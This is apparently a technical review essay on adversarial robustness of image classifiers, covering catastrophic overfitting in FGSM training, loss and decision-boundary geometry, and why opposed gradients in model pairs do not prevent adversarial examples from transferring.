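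Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, measured how accuracy varied with step length. Their network, also a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with FGSM and ε = 8/255, collapsed at around epoch 13. Before the collapse, longer steps caused more errors. Afterwards, accuracy was lowest at about 20% of the full step and rose with longer steps. They also compared steps of 20%, 60% and 100% throughout training, and the 20% step reduced accuracy the most in every epoch after the collapse. A step of that size changes each pixel by only 1.6/255 and has a Euclidean length of about 0.35, so this overshoot occurs well inside a standard perturbation budget.

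Multi-step attacks on collapsed networks also find adversarial examples closer to the original image. *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2020) tracked the distortion (the size of the change to the image) produced by a ten-step attack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The distortion was high when the FGSM-trained network was most robust, then fell along with the network's accuracy. It also fell for a two-step version of the attack, even though that version fooled the network only 16% of the time, so the strongest perturbations had moved closer to the original image before the weaker attack could reliably fool the network.

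### How training produces the reversal

Early in training, FGSM is a good substitute for a stronger attack because the gradient hardly changes within the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure this with gradient alignment, the average cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget around it. In their ResNet-18, it was 0.85 before training, consistent with networks with random weights being nearly linear, and about 0.95 just before the collapse. Until then, the average loss under PGD never exceeded 1.05 times the loss under FGSM, so training on the end of the FGSM step also protected the points along the step.

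But the training loss does not include those intermediate points. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) notes that training with large steps may lower the loss only near the edge of the perturbation budget and let it rise at smaller perturbations. Kim and colleagues show this happening around one image of a dog. Before a weight update, the network classified every point along the FGSM step correctly. After the network trained on the adversarial example at the end of the step, a small misclassified interval appeared closer to the original image.

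Once such an interval exists, FGSM cannot correct it. The gradient may point into the interval, but the full step passes over it and lands where the network already classifies correctly. The training loss is low there, so the next weight updates do little to repair the interval, and in Kim and colleagues' example it kept growing. The squared length of the input gradient rose to about 35 times its earlier value during the collapse.

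Kim and colleagues suggest that boundary distortion may cause the collapse, but the timing in Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's experiment does not fit this well. They restarted training at epoch 12 and evaluated the network batch by batch, with 196 batches to an epoch. Accuracy under PGD began to fall after about 140 batches and reached zero by batch 392. During that period, accuracy rose at all three step lengths, so the FGSM direction was becoming harmless at short distances as well as long ones. The 20% step started to cause more errors than the full step only afterwards. In this run, the network lost its robustness in other directions before the reversal along the FGSM line appeared.

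A network can also collapse without reversal. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained another network on one step of DeepFool, an attack that estimates the distance to the decision boundary and adjusts the step length for each image. The network's accuracy under PGD also fell to zero, but took about 30 epochs to do so. Longer steps remained more harmful throughout, but DeepFool's perturbations became too short to be useful for training. Catastrophic overfitting is therefore a failure of the training attack in general, which takes the form of overshoot when the step length is fixed.

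Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced the curvature to a single filter in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters, which are small patterns of weights applied to every patch of the image. They trained the network using FGSM with ε = 10/255. After the collapse, one filter had become a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that strongly amplifies pixel noise. On a clean image, its outputs were mostly negative, so most of the ReLU units behind it were off and contributed nothing to the gradient. A small amount of noise switched nearly half of them on, which added many new terms to the gradient. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not identify particular filters responsible for the collapse.

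In the ResNet-18, gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch. If the second model in an opposed pair were in this state, its gradient at the image would be almost orthogonal to its gradient at a typical point within the budget, so the opposition at the image would be weak evidence of how that model's loss changes over the rest of a step. None of these experiments moved images backward along the gradient of a collapsed network, so they do not show how often such a step would cross that network's decision boundary.

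### Shorter steps and straighter gradients

Shortening the step is one remedy for catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained networks for a budget of 8/255 and stopped each run before its robustness collapsed. Reducing the FGSM step from 8/255 to 7/255 raised accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack from 36.4% to 45.4%, compared with 45.6% for FGSM with a random start. They attribute most of the benefit of a random start to the shorter perturbation, since clipping to the budget makes the average perturbation about as long as a 7/255 step. The error of a straight-line approximation grows with the square of the distance, so a modest reduction in length can make the gradient noticeably more reliable.

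Perturbation length cannot fully explain why the random start helps, because Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli got better results without clipping. With their usual step size of ε, and if the random start is unrelated to the gradient signs, the unclipped perturbation has a root-mean-square length about 15% greater than a plain FGSM step. Training still remained stable up to ε = 11/255, compared with 8/255 for the clipped version and 5/255 for plain FGSM. At ε = 8/255, removing the clipping raised accuracy under PGD from 43.6% to 47.6%. The random start may therefore also help because the attack computes the gradient at a point other than the image itself.

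GradAlign, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's main proposal, targets the change in the gradient directly. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

1 − cos( ∇L(x), ∇L(x + η) )

η is random noise drawn uniformly from within the budget. The penalty is zero if the two gradients point the same way, and it does not depend on their lengths. The loss can therefore be steep as long as its direction of steepest increase stays roughly constant across the budget. With this penalty, FGSM training on CIFAR-10 did not collapse at any budget tested, including 32/255. Training took about three times as long as with plain FGSM because the penalty requires differentiating through the gradient.

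Opposed gradients protect a pair of models when the second model's gradient keeps its direction along the whole step, so that its loss keeps falling. A high alignment score is close to this condition. But GradAlign compares gradients at random points, which are on average about 58% as far from the image as the end of a full sign step. It therefore makes the gradient less likely to turn along the adversarial line but doesn't rule this out.

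Kim and colleagues compute the FGSM direction once, test the network at several points along it and train on the nearest misclassified point, or on the full step if there is none. This avoided the collapse and brought accuracy on training images under seven-step PGD close to 100%. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) instead trains the network to be closer to linear around each image. Its plots show a misclassified interval in an FGSM-trained network and none in the linearized one, whose loss surface is much flatter.

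The risk of collapse also varies from image to image. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* divided CIFAR-10 into subsets by gradient length and trained a separate network on each. As the step size increased, the networks trained on images with long gradients collapsed first. One step size for the whole dataset can therefore be safe for some images and too large for others.

### Where longer steps do more harm

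Many trained networks show no overshoot over the distances tested. In Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's network, longer FGSM steps were consistently more harmful until the collapse. On ImageNet, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse in plain FGSM training with budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, and gradient alignment declined gradually rather than suddenly. Sharp reversals inside the budget are therefore common after this kind of training failure but not a general property of trained networks.

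*Geometry Is Not Robustness* tracked the loss through 20 steps of PGD in three versions of a small convolutional network that classified Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. One version had ordinary training, and the other two had adversarial training with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. For each version, the study attacked each of 3,000 correctly classified images once, with a budget of 0.1. The mean loss rose steadily in all three networks and then levelled off. It rose quickly in the ordinary network and much more slowly in the other two.

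These curves show that an attack that keeps updating its direction can usually keep raising the loss, even in networks where one long step might overshoot. They do not rule out overshoot along a straight line, because PGD changes direction whenever the gradient does. The mean loss over 3,000 images can also rise while the loss on some of them falls.

The two adversarially trained networks ended with similar mean losses, 0.388 and 0.440, under attacks with a budget of 0.1. This is expected, since their accuracies at that budget were also similar, at 73.0% and 75.3%. At a budget of 0.2, however, their accuracies were 8.4% and 68.2%. The study takes this contrast as evidence that the loss curve is a poor measure of robustness, but the comparison mainly shows that the loss within one budget is a poor guide to accuracy at larger budgets.

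The study's gradient measurements are more informative about overshoot. At the first PGD step, the cosine similarity between successive gradients averaged 0.76 in the network trained with a budget of 0.1 and 0.20 in the one trained with 0.2. The second network's gradient turned sharply over one step of at most 0.025 per pixel, yet this network was more robust at both budgets. A gradient can change direction considerably without the loss reversing or the image reaching a decision boundary, particularly if the gradient is small or the margin is large.

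## Critical points in weight space and in input space

Neural networks are known for having very many critical points, but most studies of them concern the loss as a function of the weights. An adversarial step changes the input, so these studies do not predict where it will turn. They are more relevant to whether two separately trained networks are likely to have different decision boundaries.

### Minima and saddles in weight space

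Many minima in weight space are copies of one another. Swapping two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, gives a different point in weight space but leaves the network's function unchanged. A layer of 500 distinct hidden units has 500! orderings, a number with 1,135 digits, so each minimum has at least that many copies, all with the same decision boundary.

*Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) argues that saddles vastly outnumber local minima in large networks. A critical point is a minimum only if every eigenvalue of the Hessian is positive. If each eigenvalue were equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the rest, only about one critical point in a million would be a minimum in a space of 20 weights. Real eigenvalues are not independent, and negative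 ones are less common where the loss is low, so local minima tend to have a low loss.

*The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (Choromanska, Henaff et al., 2015) reaches a similar conclusion by treating the loss of a ReLU network as the energy of a spin glass, a physics model of a disordered magnet. In that model, most local minima of a large network have a loss only slightly above the global minimum. The result depends on strong assumptions, including that the inputs on different paths through the network are independent, which is not true of images.

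Exact results exist only for much simpler networks. *Landscape analysis for shallow neural networks* (Ibragimov, Mukhammadiev and Salimova, 2026) classifies every critical point of a network with one input, one output and one hidden layer. Each hidden unit computes w(ax + b)³, and the network adds these outputs to a constant. The target is a sloping straight line on an interval, and the loss is the squared error integrated over that interval rather than computed on a finite sample.

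This loss has no local maxima. A network with three or more hidden units can match the line exactly, provided that at least three units have different ratios b/a. With fewer units, the loss can approach zero only if the weights grow without limit. There are also local minima at which the loss is not zero, and at all of them the network computes the same curve:

N(x) = f(c) + (28s / 5ℓ²)(x − c)³

Here f is the target line, with slope s, and the interval has length ℓ and midpoint c. This curve is the best fit to the line by a cubic of this form, and it has 16% of the loss of the best constant function. A set of weights that computes this curve is a local minimum if exactly one hidden unit slopes the same way as the target, and a saddle if more than one does. At the remaining saddles, the network computes either a constant or one of two off-centre cubics.

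The critical points form continuous families, because multiplying a and b by any nonzero number and dividing w by the cube of that number leaves the unit's output unchanged. Yet the network computes only five different functions at these points: the target, the centred cubic, the constant and the two off-centre cubics. An image classifier is far more complicated, but the example shows that a network can have many critical points in weight space and compute only a few different functions at them.

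A trained classifier may not be at a critical point of its training loss. If a network classifies every training image correctly, multiplying the weights and biases of its last layer by a number slightly above one increases every margin and lowers the cross-entropy loss. The gradient with respect to the weights therefore cannot be zero, unless the training loss also penalizes large weights.

Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, found that simple curves in weight space connect the minima reached by separately trained networks, and that the loss stays low along these curves. These minima are therefore not isolated. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, found that networks trained from different random starting weights make different predictions even when a path of low loss connects them.

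Disagreement of this kind is good evidence that the boundaries differ somewhere, but it gives little information about the boundaries around a correctly classified image. Two classifiers that are each 95% accurate can disagree on at most 10% of the test images, because at least one of them must be wrong whenever they disagree. They make the same prediction on the remaining images, but their nearest boundaries there could lie in the same direction or in different directions.

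### Distant weights and similar features

Wiedeman and Wang (2021), in *Disrupting Adversarial Transferability in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether networks with distant weights are vulnerable to different perturbations. They trained pairs of convolutional networks with the same architecture on MNIST, adding a loss term that pushed the squared distance between the two sets of weights toward a chosen value, from 1,000 to 3,000. They made FGSM examples on one network and measured how many of the examples that fooled it also fooled the other. Larger perturbations transferred more often, but the distance between the weights did not correlate with transfer.

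The symmetry between hidden units makes this less surprising. A network and a copy with reordered hidden units may be far apart in weight space, but they compute the same function, so every adversarial example transfers between them. Weight distance could predict transfer only if it also measured how much the functions differed.

Wiedeman and Wang next compared the two networks' features, the outputs of a late hidden layer. They fitted one network's features as a linear function of the other's, plus a constant. They report an average correlation of less than 0.975 but call it high, so "less than" is probably a misprint for "greater than". After they compressed the two sets of features to a single dimension, a straight line accounted for 99.1% of the variation (R² = 0.991). The correlation was also high on adversarial images and at every weight distance.

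To test whether this similarity contributes to transfer, Wiedeman and Wang trained other pairs with a penalty on the linear relation between their features. The R² of the compressed features fell to 0.605, and transfer fell considerably. The effect was smaller for large perturbations, many of which still transferred. Average accuracy on ordinary digits was 95.4% for convolutional pairs trained with the penalty and 94.5% for those trained without it, so the penalty did not reduce transfer by making these networks less accurate. Fully connected networks were less accurate with the penalty, at 96.2% compared with 98.2%.

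These experiments used small networks trained in pairs on one easy dataset, so the lack of any correlation with weight distance may not hold elsewhere. They are still a clear counterexample to the argument that two networks in different minima must have different weaknesses. Networks in different minima can have different boundaries, but finding out whether two particular networks do near a given image requires measuring their functions in input space.

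### Turning at a kink

A ReLU network's scores are linear within each region of input space, so the margin of a two-class network has no critical points inside a region unless it is constant throughout that region. The slope along a step can change only at a kink on the border between two regions.

A kink can reverse the effect of a step even if the model has no critical point anywhere. Consider an invented two-class model with two inputs, a and b, and the margin

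m(a, b) = 1 + a − ReLU(1.6a + 1.2b − 0.8)

At the origin, the ReLU term is zero, the margin is 1 and its gradient is (1, 0). A step along this gradient raises the margin to 1.5 at a = 0.5, where the ReLU unit switches on. From there, the gradient is (−0.6, −1.2), so the margin falls along the step and reaches zero at a = 3. The gradient is nonzero in both regions, and the kink is not a peak because the margin still rises along the border between the regions in the direction of increasing a. The margin switches from rising to falling along the step only because the step is confined to one line.

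If this were model B in an exactly opposed pair, a step up A's loss gradient would initially follow B's margin gradient. B's margin starts to fall only if its gradient turns by more than 90 degrees, as it does in this example. A sign step needs less of a turn because it is already at an angle to the gradient. If the pixel slopes follow a bell curve, that angle is about 37 degrees, so a further turn of about 53 degrees in an unfavourable direction is enough.

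In networks with more than two classes, a step can also overshoot without leaving a linear region. The margin is the smallest gap between the correct class's score and any other score. Within a region each gap is linear, and the smallest of several linear functions can change from rising to falling along a line, but not from falling to rising. For example, if the gap after a step of size t is 1 + 2t for class 2 and 3 − 2t for class 3, the margin rises from 1 to 2 at t = 0.5, where the gap to class 3 becomes the smaller one, and then falls to zero at t = 1.5.

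Such a turn can make model B wrong after an initial improvement. Model A cannot recover from an attack in the same way, because a margin that has started to fall keeps falling until the input leaves the region. The same holds for the cross-entropy loss, which is convex within each region and so can fall and then rise, but not rise and then fall. An attack that overshoots on the model it targets must therefore have crossed at least one region border, while it can overshoot on a second model with or without crossing one.

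### Many maxima around one image

To explore the loss around individual images, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points within the perturbation budget for each of five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, continuing each run until the loss stopped rising. The final losses were very similar from run to run, with no extreme outliers, in both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, but they were much lower in the adversarially trained ones.

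The end points had similar losses but were far apart. The distance between two of them was typically close to that between two random points within the budget, which is about 1.42 for a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 8/255. The angles between end points were close to 90 degrees. On the straight line between two end points, the loss was highest at the ends and dipped by a constant factor in the middle, where it was still considerably higher than at a random point within the budget.

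As an input moves from one maximum toward another, its loss falls into the dip and then rises, so the loss can reverse along lines inside an ordinary perturbation budget. Those lines start at adversarial examples rather than at the original image, so an attack on a second model would not follow them.

Mądry and colleagues call the end points local maxima, but many of them may not be critical points, because PGD can also end at the edge of the budget with the gradient still pointing outward. A linear model has no critical points, yet its loss has a maximum within the budget, at the corner that FGSM finds. The number of different end points therefore depends on the budget as well as the network.

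For a pair with opposed gradients, the spread of the end points matters more than their number. The gradient at the original image predicts the effect of moving along a single line, but most of the successful perturbations may lie well away from that line. Mądry and colleagues also found that the correlation between perturbations and the original gradient weakened as the budget grew. A perturbation at right angles to B's gradient has no first-order effect on B, so we cannot infer from the opposed gradients whether it would help or harm B.

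The final losses were similar, which suggests that a few restarts usually find a maximum about as high as any that gradient attacks can reach. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated, much higher maxima could exist that PGD does not find. The experiment also examined one network at a time, so it does not show how often the maxima of two networks coincide.

### Shattered gradients

The gradient may change direction many times over the length of a step. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied how gradients at different inputs are related in deep networks with random weights. In plain feedforward networks, the correlation between these gradients fell exponentially with depth, until they resembled white noise. It fell much more slowly in networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's input around it and add it to the output. Most modern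 image classifiers have skip connections, and training changes the weights, so the white-noise result does not describe the networks that attackers usually face.

An invented example shows how rapid variation can produce opposed gradients in two models that are almost identical. Let the input be a single number x between 0 and 1, and let the models' outputs be

f_A(x) = x

f_B(x) = x + 0.01·sin(1000x)

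Both models choose one class if the output is above 0.5 and the other if it is below. The outputs never differ by more than 0.01, and their correlation is above 0.999. But B's slope is 1 + 10·cos(1000x), which ranges from −9 to 11. At about 47% of inputs it is negative and therefore opposed to A's slope. Each interval of opposed slopes is only about 0.003 wide, and every point on B's boundary lies within 0.01 of A's. The high feature correlations that Wiedeman and Wang measured are likewise compatible with opposed gradients at some inputs.

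Averaging B's slope over any interval of length 0.1 removes most of the variation and gives a value between 0.8 and 1.2, close to A's slope of 1. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) applies the same idea to attacks, replacing the gradient at the image with an average of gradients from a small neighbourhood around it. It reports that the resulting perturbations transfer better on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This suggests that some of the difference between two networks' gradients is local variation and that their broader slopes are more alike. If so, the cosine similarity at a single point may understate how similar two networks are.

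Wu and colleagues also found that attacks transfer better from simpler networks. On MNIST, FGSM examples from a network with no hidden layers fooled deeper networks 63% to 64% of the time, while examples from a network with eight hidden layers fooled the others only 29% to 31% of the time. This is consistent with the shattered-gradient explanation, because a network without hidden layers has linear scores, whose gradients cannot shatter. However, the networks also differed in other ways, and Wu and colleagues say they do not fully understand the effect of depth.

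Transfer between larger networks was often asymmetric, as it was in Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment. On ImageNet, with a budget of 15/255, five-step attacks on DenseNet-121 fooled VGG-13 on 58.7% of images, but attacks on VGG-13 fooled DenseNet-121 on only 15.9%. Wu and colleagues conclude that similar boundaries cannot fully explain transfer, because similarity is symmetric. However, an attack depends on more than where the boundaries are. It follows the source network's gradient and succeeds more easily if the target's margin is small, and neither factor is symmetric.

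### Curvature of the loss and of the boundary

The loss can curve strongly over inputs even when it is nearly flat over weights, and adversarial training can push the two curvatures in opposite directions. In work on curvature regularization, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that adversarial training greatly reduced the curvature of the loss over inputs, and that penalizing this curvature directly gave similar robustness in their tests. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020) examined the loss over weights and reported that adversarial training with large perturbation budgets increased its curvature and led to sharper minima. A sharp minimum in weight space is therefore no evidence that an adversarial step will overshoot.

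Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Study of the Topology and Geometry of Deep Networks*, found that the decision boundary near natural images was almost flat in most directions and curved significantly in only a few. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, propose a new way to measure this curvature, which they say corrects errors in earlier estimates.

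Paiton and colleagues search for the shortest perturbation that takes an image to a decision boundary, then repeatedly search for the shortest one perpendicular to all the previous ones, for up to 50 directions. In two kinds of ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the distance to the boundary, measured over 100 test images, grew slowly and smoothly with each added direction. The boundary also stayed close in most directions between these. These results are evidence against the older idea that adversarial examples are isolated points, and they are consistent with the widely separated end points that Mądry and colleagues found.

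Two networks could still be vulnerable in different directions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so if each network had 50 vulnerable directions, unrelated to the other's, a vulnerable direction of one network would on average have only about 1.6% of its squared length in the space spanned by the other's. The large number of vulnerable directions does not by itself explain transfer, because the networks must also share some of them. Paiton and colleagues do not compare the vulnerable directions of different networks.

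They calculate the boundary's curvature from the difference between two class scores. For a direction u of length one that runs along the boundary, the curvature is, apart from its sign,

uᵀHu / ‖∇F‖

where F is the difference between the scores and H is its Hessian. They call the curvature positive if the boundary bends inward toward the image and negative if it bends outward. At every boundary point they examined, the boundary bent inward in some directions and outward in others. In ordinarily trained networks, the average curvature tended to be negative. Adversarial training moved the boundary farther from the image and made it flatter.

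Positive curvature has a limit at the closest boundary point. If the boundary bent around the image with a radius smaller than that point's distance from the image, another part of the boundary would be closer. Negative curvature has no such limit.

These measurements describe the boundary's curvature in directions tangent to it. Whether a step toward or away from the boundary overshoots depends instead on vᵀHv, the curvature along the step direction v, and knowing that the boundary is perfectly flat does not determine this quantity. For example, a model with the margin sin(w · x) has flat, parallel boundaries wherever w · x is a multiple of π. An input at w · x = 1 has a positive margin, and a step along its gradient raises the margin until w · x = π/2. Beyond that point the margin falls, and a long enough step crosses another boundary at w · x = π.

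Flat boundaries are therefore weaker evidence against overshoot than low curvature of the margin or loss along the step. The formula also requires a smooth network. In a ReLU network, the boundary between two classes consists of flat pieces joined at creases, so its curvature is zero almost everywhere even if the whole boundary bends sharply. Paiton and colleagues leave such networks to future work.

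### Boundary volume and vanishing gradients

Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, estimate the volume of a network's decision boundary in a chosen part of input space, where volume is the high-dimensional counterpart of surface area. They sample random points, apply a short FGSM step to each and count how many change class. The points that change class lie in a thin layer around the boundary, and the volume of such a layer is approximately its thickness multiplied by the volume of the boundary.

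Among convolutional networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with different rates of dropout (which randomly disables connections during training), the more accurate ones had less boundary. The relation was less consistent in fully connected networks. By a classical result in geometry, the expected number of times a randomly placed line segment crosses a surface is proportional to the surface's volume, so a network with less boundary should have fewer crossings along random lines. But an attacker does not choose lines at random, so the same network can still have a boundary very close to an image in the attacked direction.

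Burfitt and colleagues also found another way in which a gradient can be misleading. In networks that continued training long after the test loss had reached its minimum, the loss gradient was often extremely small far from the boundary, and in many cases its computed value was exactly zero. They attribute this to the network's convergence in those regions, and found FGSM much less effective there.

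Some of these zeros may come from the factor 1 − p_y in the loss gradient, which is only about two billionths in a two-class model with a margin of 20. A zero loss gradient is therefore not evidence that the margin itself has a critical point. Cosine similarity with another model's gradient is also undefined when the computed gradient is zero, and may be mostly rounding error when it is tiny.

### Slopes in directions that the data never use

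Training controls a network's scores on the training images, but does not directly control how fast those scores change in directions in which the images never vary. In *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) created such directions by inserting rows and columns of constant pixels into CIFAR-10 images, then trained a ResNet-18 on the enlarged images. Accuracy on unaltered images rose from 90.47% to 95.63%.

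A 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255, applied to both the inserted and the real pixels, reduced the network's accuracy to zero. When Bai and colleagues reset the inserted pixels to their usual values before classification, accuracy returned to 88.11%. They conclude that training had created steep slopes, or "sharp boundaries", along the inserted pixels, and that this was the trade-off for the higher accuracy.

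The evidence for steep slopes is stronger than the evidence for a loss of robustness. Under the same attack, the ordinary network had an accuracy of only 0.07%, so it had almost no robustness to lose. The attack also did not account for the reset. An attacker who knew about the reset could keep the inserted pixels constant and search for harmful changes to the real ones. After a ten-step attack, the reset restored accuracy to only 60.02%, which shows that changes to the real pixels could still lower accuracy considerably.

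A max-norm budget limits each pixel separately, so the attack did not have to choose between changing inserted and real pixels. PGD could also change the real pixels by up to 8/255, but it calculated most of those changes after the inserted pixels had moved. These changes had little effect once the inserted pixels were restored, which suggests that the gradient for the real pixels depended strongly on the inserted ones.

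Unused directions also make it possible for two models to have strongly opposed gradients and the same boundary on all normal images. Suppose that two linear models have identical slopes for the real pixels, with a combined length of g, and exactly opposite slopes for the inserted pixels, with a combined length of k. The cosine similarity of their margin gradients is

(g² − k²) / (g² + k²)

which is −0.98 if k is ten times g. As long as the inserted pixels keep their usual values, the two margins are equal at every image. If both models classify an image correctly with margin m, an attacker who changes only the real pixels fools both of them at a Euclidean distance of m/g.

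This is exactly the distance needed to fool a single model that has the same slopes for the real pixels and ignores the inserted ones. An attacker who uses all the pixels can fool either of the two models alone with a change about ten times smaller. The opposed slopes therefore make each model much easier to fool separately, but they don't make the pair any harder to fool than the simpler model.

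## Why opposed gradients do not fix where two boundaries lie

As the example with inserted pixels shows, two linear models can have nearly opposed gradients and still share a boundary on every normal image. If two accurate models have exactly opposed gradients, however, at least one of them must be nonlinear. A nonlinear model's boundary can lie almost anywhere relative to its gradient at one input, including very close to the other model's boundary.

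### Two accurate linear classifiers

With two classes, let h(x) be the score of class 1 minus the score of class 2. The margin is h at an input of class 1 and −h at an input of class 2. If A and B are linear and their gradients are exactly opposed, then

h_A(x) = w · x + b_A

h_B(x) = −c(w · x) + b_B

for some positive number c. Both scores depend only on w · x, the position of x along a single axis. A chooses class 1 at positions above −b_A, and B chooses class 1 at positions below b_B/c. If −b_A is the lower of these two positions, both models choose class 1 between them, but there is no position at which both choose class 2. If −b_A is the higher position, both choose class 2 between them and never agree on class 1.

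There is therefore always one class on which the two models are never both right. If the classes are equally common, the two error rates add up to at least 50%, so one of the models is wrong at least 25% of the time.

Near-opposition is possible for accurate linear models, but it brings their boundaries closer to the data. Suppose that both models correctly classify x, from class 1, and x′, from class 2. Let D be the distance between these inputs, r the distance from each of them to each boundary, and s the cosine similarity of the gradients. Adding the two models' gradient directions, each scaled to length one, gives a vector of length √(2 + 2s). Moving from x′ to x has to cover a distance of 2r along each gradient direction, or 4r in total, so

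r ≤ D·√((1 + s)/8)

At s = −0.98, r is at most 5% of D. The shortest perturbation that reaches both boundaries has length r·√(2/(1 + s)). Because of the limit on r, this length is at most D/2 for every value of s. A single linear model can also have its boundary at a distance of D/2 from both examples, so by this measure an accurate linear pair is no better than the best single model.

The class averages also limit how strongly the gradients of two linear models can oppose each other. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) argue that, under natural assumptions, moving inputs along the difference between the two class averages will fool any linear classifier with a low error rate. On the task of telling handwritten 3s from 7s, their linear model's weights had a cosine similarity of 0.55 with that difference. If two linear models both have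 this similarity, their weights can be at most 113 degrees apart, so the cosine similarity of their gradients cannot be below about −0.40.

The same shift, whose direction came from the data and not from any model's gradient, also caused errors in nonlinear models. With a Euclidean length of 4, it reduced accuracy from 98.2% to 39% for the linear model, from 99.3% to 51% for a quadratic model, from 99.3% to 43% for a deep neural network and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network. The linear model misclassified 61% of the shifted digits and the deep network 57%, so at least 18% of the digits were misclassified by both. Models trained on the same classes can therefore share a vulnerable direction that comes from the data.

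### The line between two examples

Two accurate nonlinear models can have exactly opposed gradients at an input, but both still have to separate the classes. If models F and G both correctly classify an example x of class 1 and an example x′ of class 2, then h_F and h_G are both positive at x and negative at x′. Scores change continuously, so h_F and h_G each pass through zero somewhere on the straight line from x to x′, and both boundaries cross that line.

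If the gradients are exactly opposed at x, the two models' slopes along the line start with opposite signs, unless the line is perpendicular to both gradients. So one model's h, say F's, rises at first. Since F's h must be negative by the end of the line, it has to start falling before it reaches F's boundary. On a line between two examples that both models classify correctly, one model of an opposed pair always overshoots if the step is long enough.

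The argument applies to the whole distance between the examples and does not show that the turn happens within a small budget ε. Suppose that x and x′ are 5 units apart, that h_F is 1 at x and −1 at x′, and that its starting slope is 1. The two models could follow

h_F(t) = 1 + t − 0.28t²

h_G(t) = 1 − t

F starts to fall at t ≈ 1.8 and reaches its boundary at t ≈ 4.4, while G reaches its boundary at t = 1, so no step shorter than 4.4 along this line fools both models. F's curvature has magnitude 0.56. By the smoothness inequality, F could not fall to −1 in time if the magnitude of its curvature stayed below that value.

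For logistic regression on MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues measured an average distance of about 4 from a digit to the boundary in the direction of the nearest test digit from another class. A sign step that changes all 784 pixels by 0.1 has a length of 2.8, so it would usually stop short of that boundary even if it pointed straight at the other digit. A pair with opposed gradients can be accurate on both classes only if the gradients change direction somewhere, but an attacker with a small budget may not be able to reach that point.

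### Two models that oscillate around the same line

At the other extreme, the turn comes almost immediately and the boundaries nearly coincide, much as in the earlier example of shattered gradients. In this invented example, both models oscillate. Let u be the distance along a line from an input that both models classify correctly, and let their margins be

margin_F(u) = 1 − u + 0.05·sin(40u)

margin_G(u) = 1 − u − 0.05·sin(40u)

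The slopes are −1 + 2·cos(40u) for F and −1 − 2·cos(40u) for G. At u = 0 they are +1 and −3, so a small increase in u lowers G and raises F. The slopes have opposite signs wherever cos(40u) is above 1/2 or below −1/2, which covers about two thirds of the line. Each margin has 13 turning points between u = 0 and u = 1.

Both boundaries must lie between u = 0.95 and u = 1.05, because the sine terms never change a margin by more than 0.05. G's boundary is at u ≈ 0.963 and F's is at u ≈ 1.014, so an attacker who has just fooled G needs a step only about 5% longer to fool F as well. F's margin peaks at 1.017 when u ≈ 0.026 and is back at its starting value by u ≈ 0.047, so the opposed gradients at the start barely delay the attack on F.

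The example depends on high curvature, which reaches 80 in both models. If we replace 0.05 by a and 40 by k, the boundaries lie within a of u = 1, and the starting slopes are opposed only if ak is greater than 1. When they are opposed, the curvature reaches ak², which is greater than k and therefore greater than 1/a. Opposed models of this form can have boundaries as close together as we like, but only if their curvature grows without limit. If the curvature cannot exceed β, the oscillation's height a must be greater than 1/β.

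*TRS* illustrates the same problem for orthogonal gradients. If two models are not smooth, their boundaries can be arbitrarily close but orthogonal almost everywhere. A theorem that limits the transfer of adversarial examples therefore needs a limit on curvature as well as on gradient similarity.

### An upper bound on transfer

*TRS* defines transfer at an input x as the event that F and G are both right at x and both wrong at the attacked input. A targeted version requires both to output the same wrong label, which the attacker has chosen. The step δ has a Euclidean length of at most ε. For untargeted attacks, the probability of transfer over the data is at most

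(ξ_F + ξ_G) / [ ℓ_min − εB(1 + √((1 + S̄)/2)) − βε² ]

provided that the denominator is positive.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ξ_F, ξ_G | Average loss of each model on unaltered inputs |
| ℓ_min | Lowest loss that either model gives to any wrong label at any unaltered input |
| B | Upper bound on the length of either model's input gradient |
| S̄ | Highest cosine similarity between the two input gradients, over all inputs and labels |
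| β | Smoothness constant of both models |

The proof starts from the fact that a successful attack must leave the loss for the correct label higher than the loss for the wrong label in each model. Over a step of length ε, the loss for the wrong label can fall by at most εB + βε²/2, and the loss for the correct label can rise by at most δ · ∇L + βε²/2.

A single step cannot point along two different gradients. The step that best aligns with both points halfway between them, and the cosine of its angle to each is √((1 + S̄)/2) when their cosine similarity is S̄. For at least one of the two models, δ · ∇L is therefore at most εB times this cosine. The attack can succeed on that model only if its loss for the correct label was already at least the denominator. By Markov's inequality, the share of inputs with such a high loss is at most the average loss divided by the denominator.

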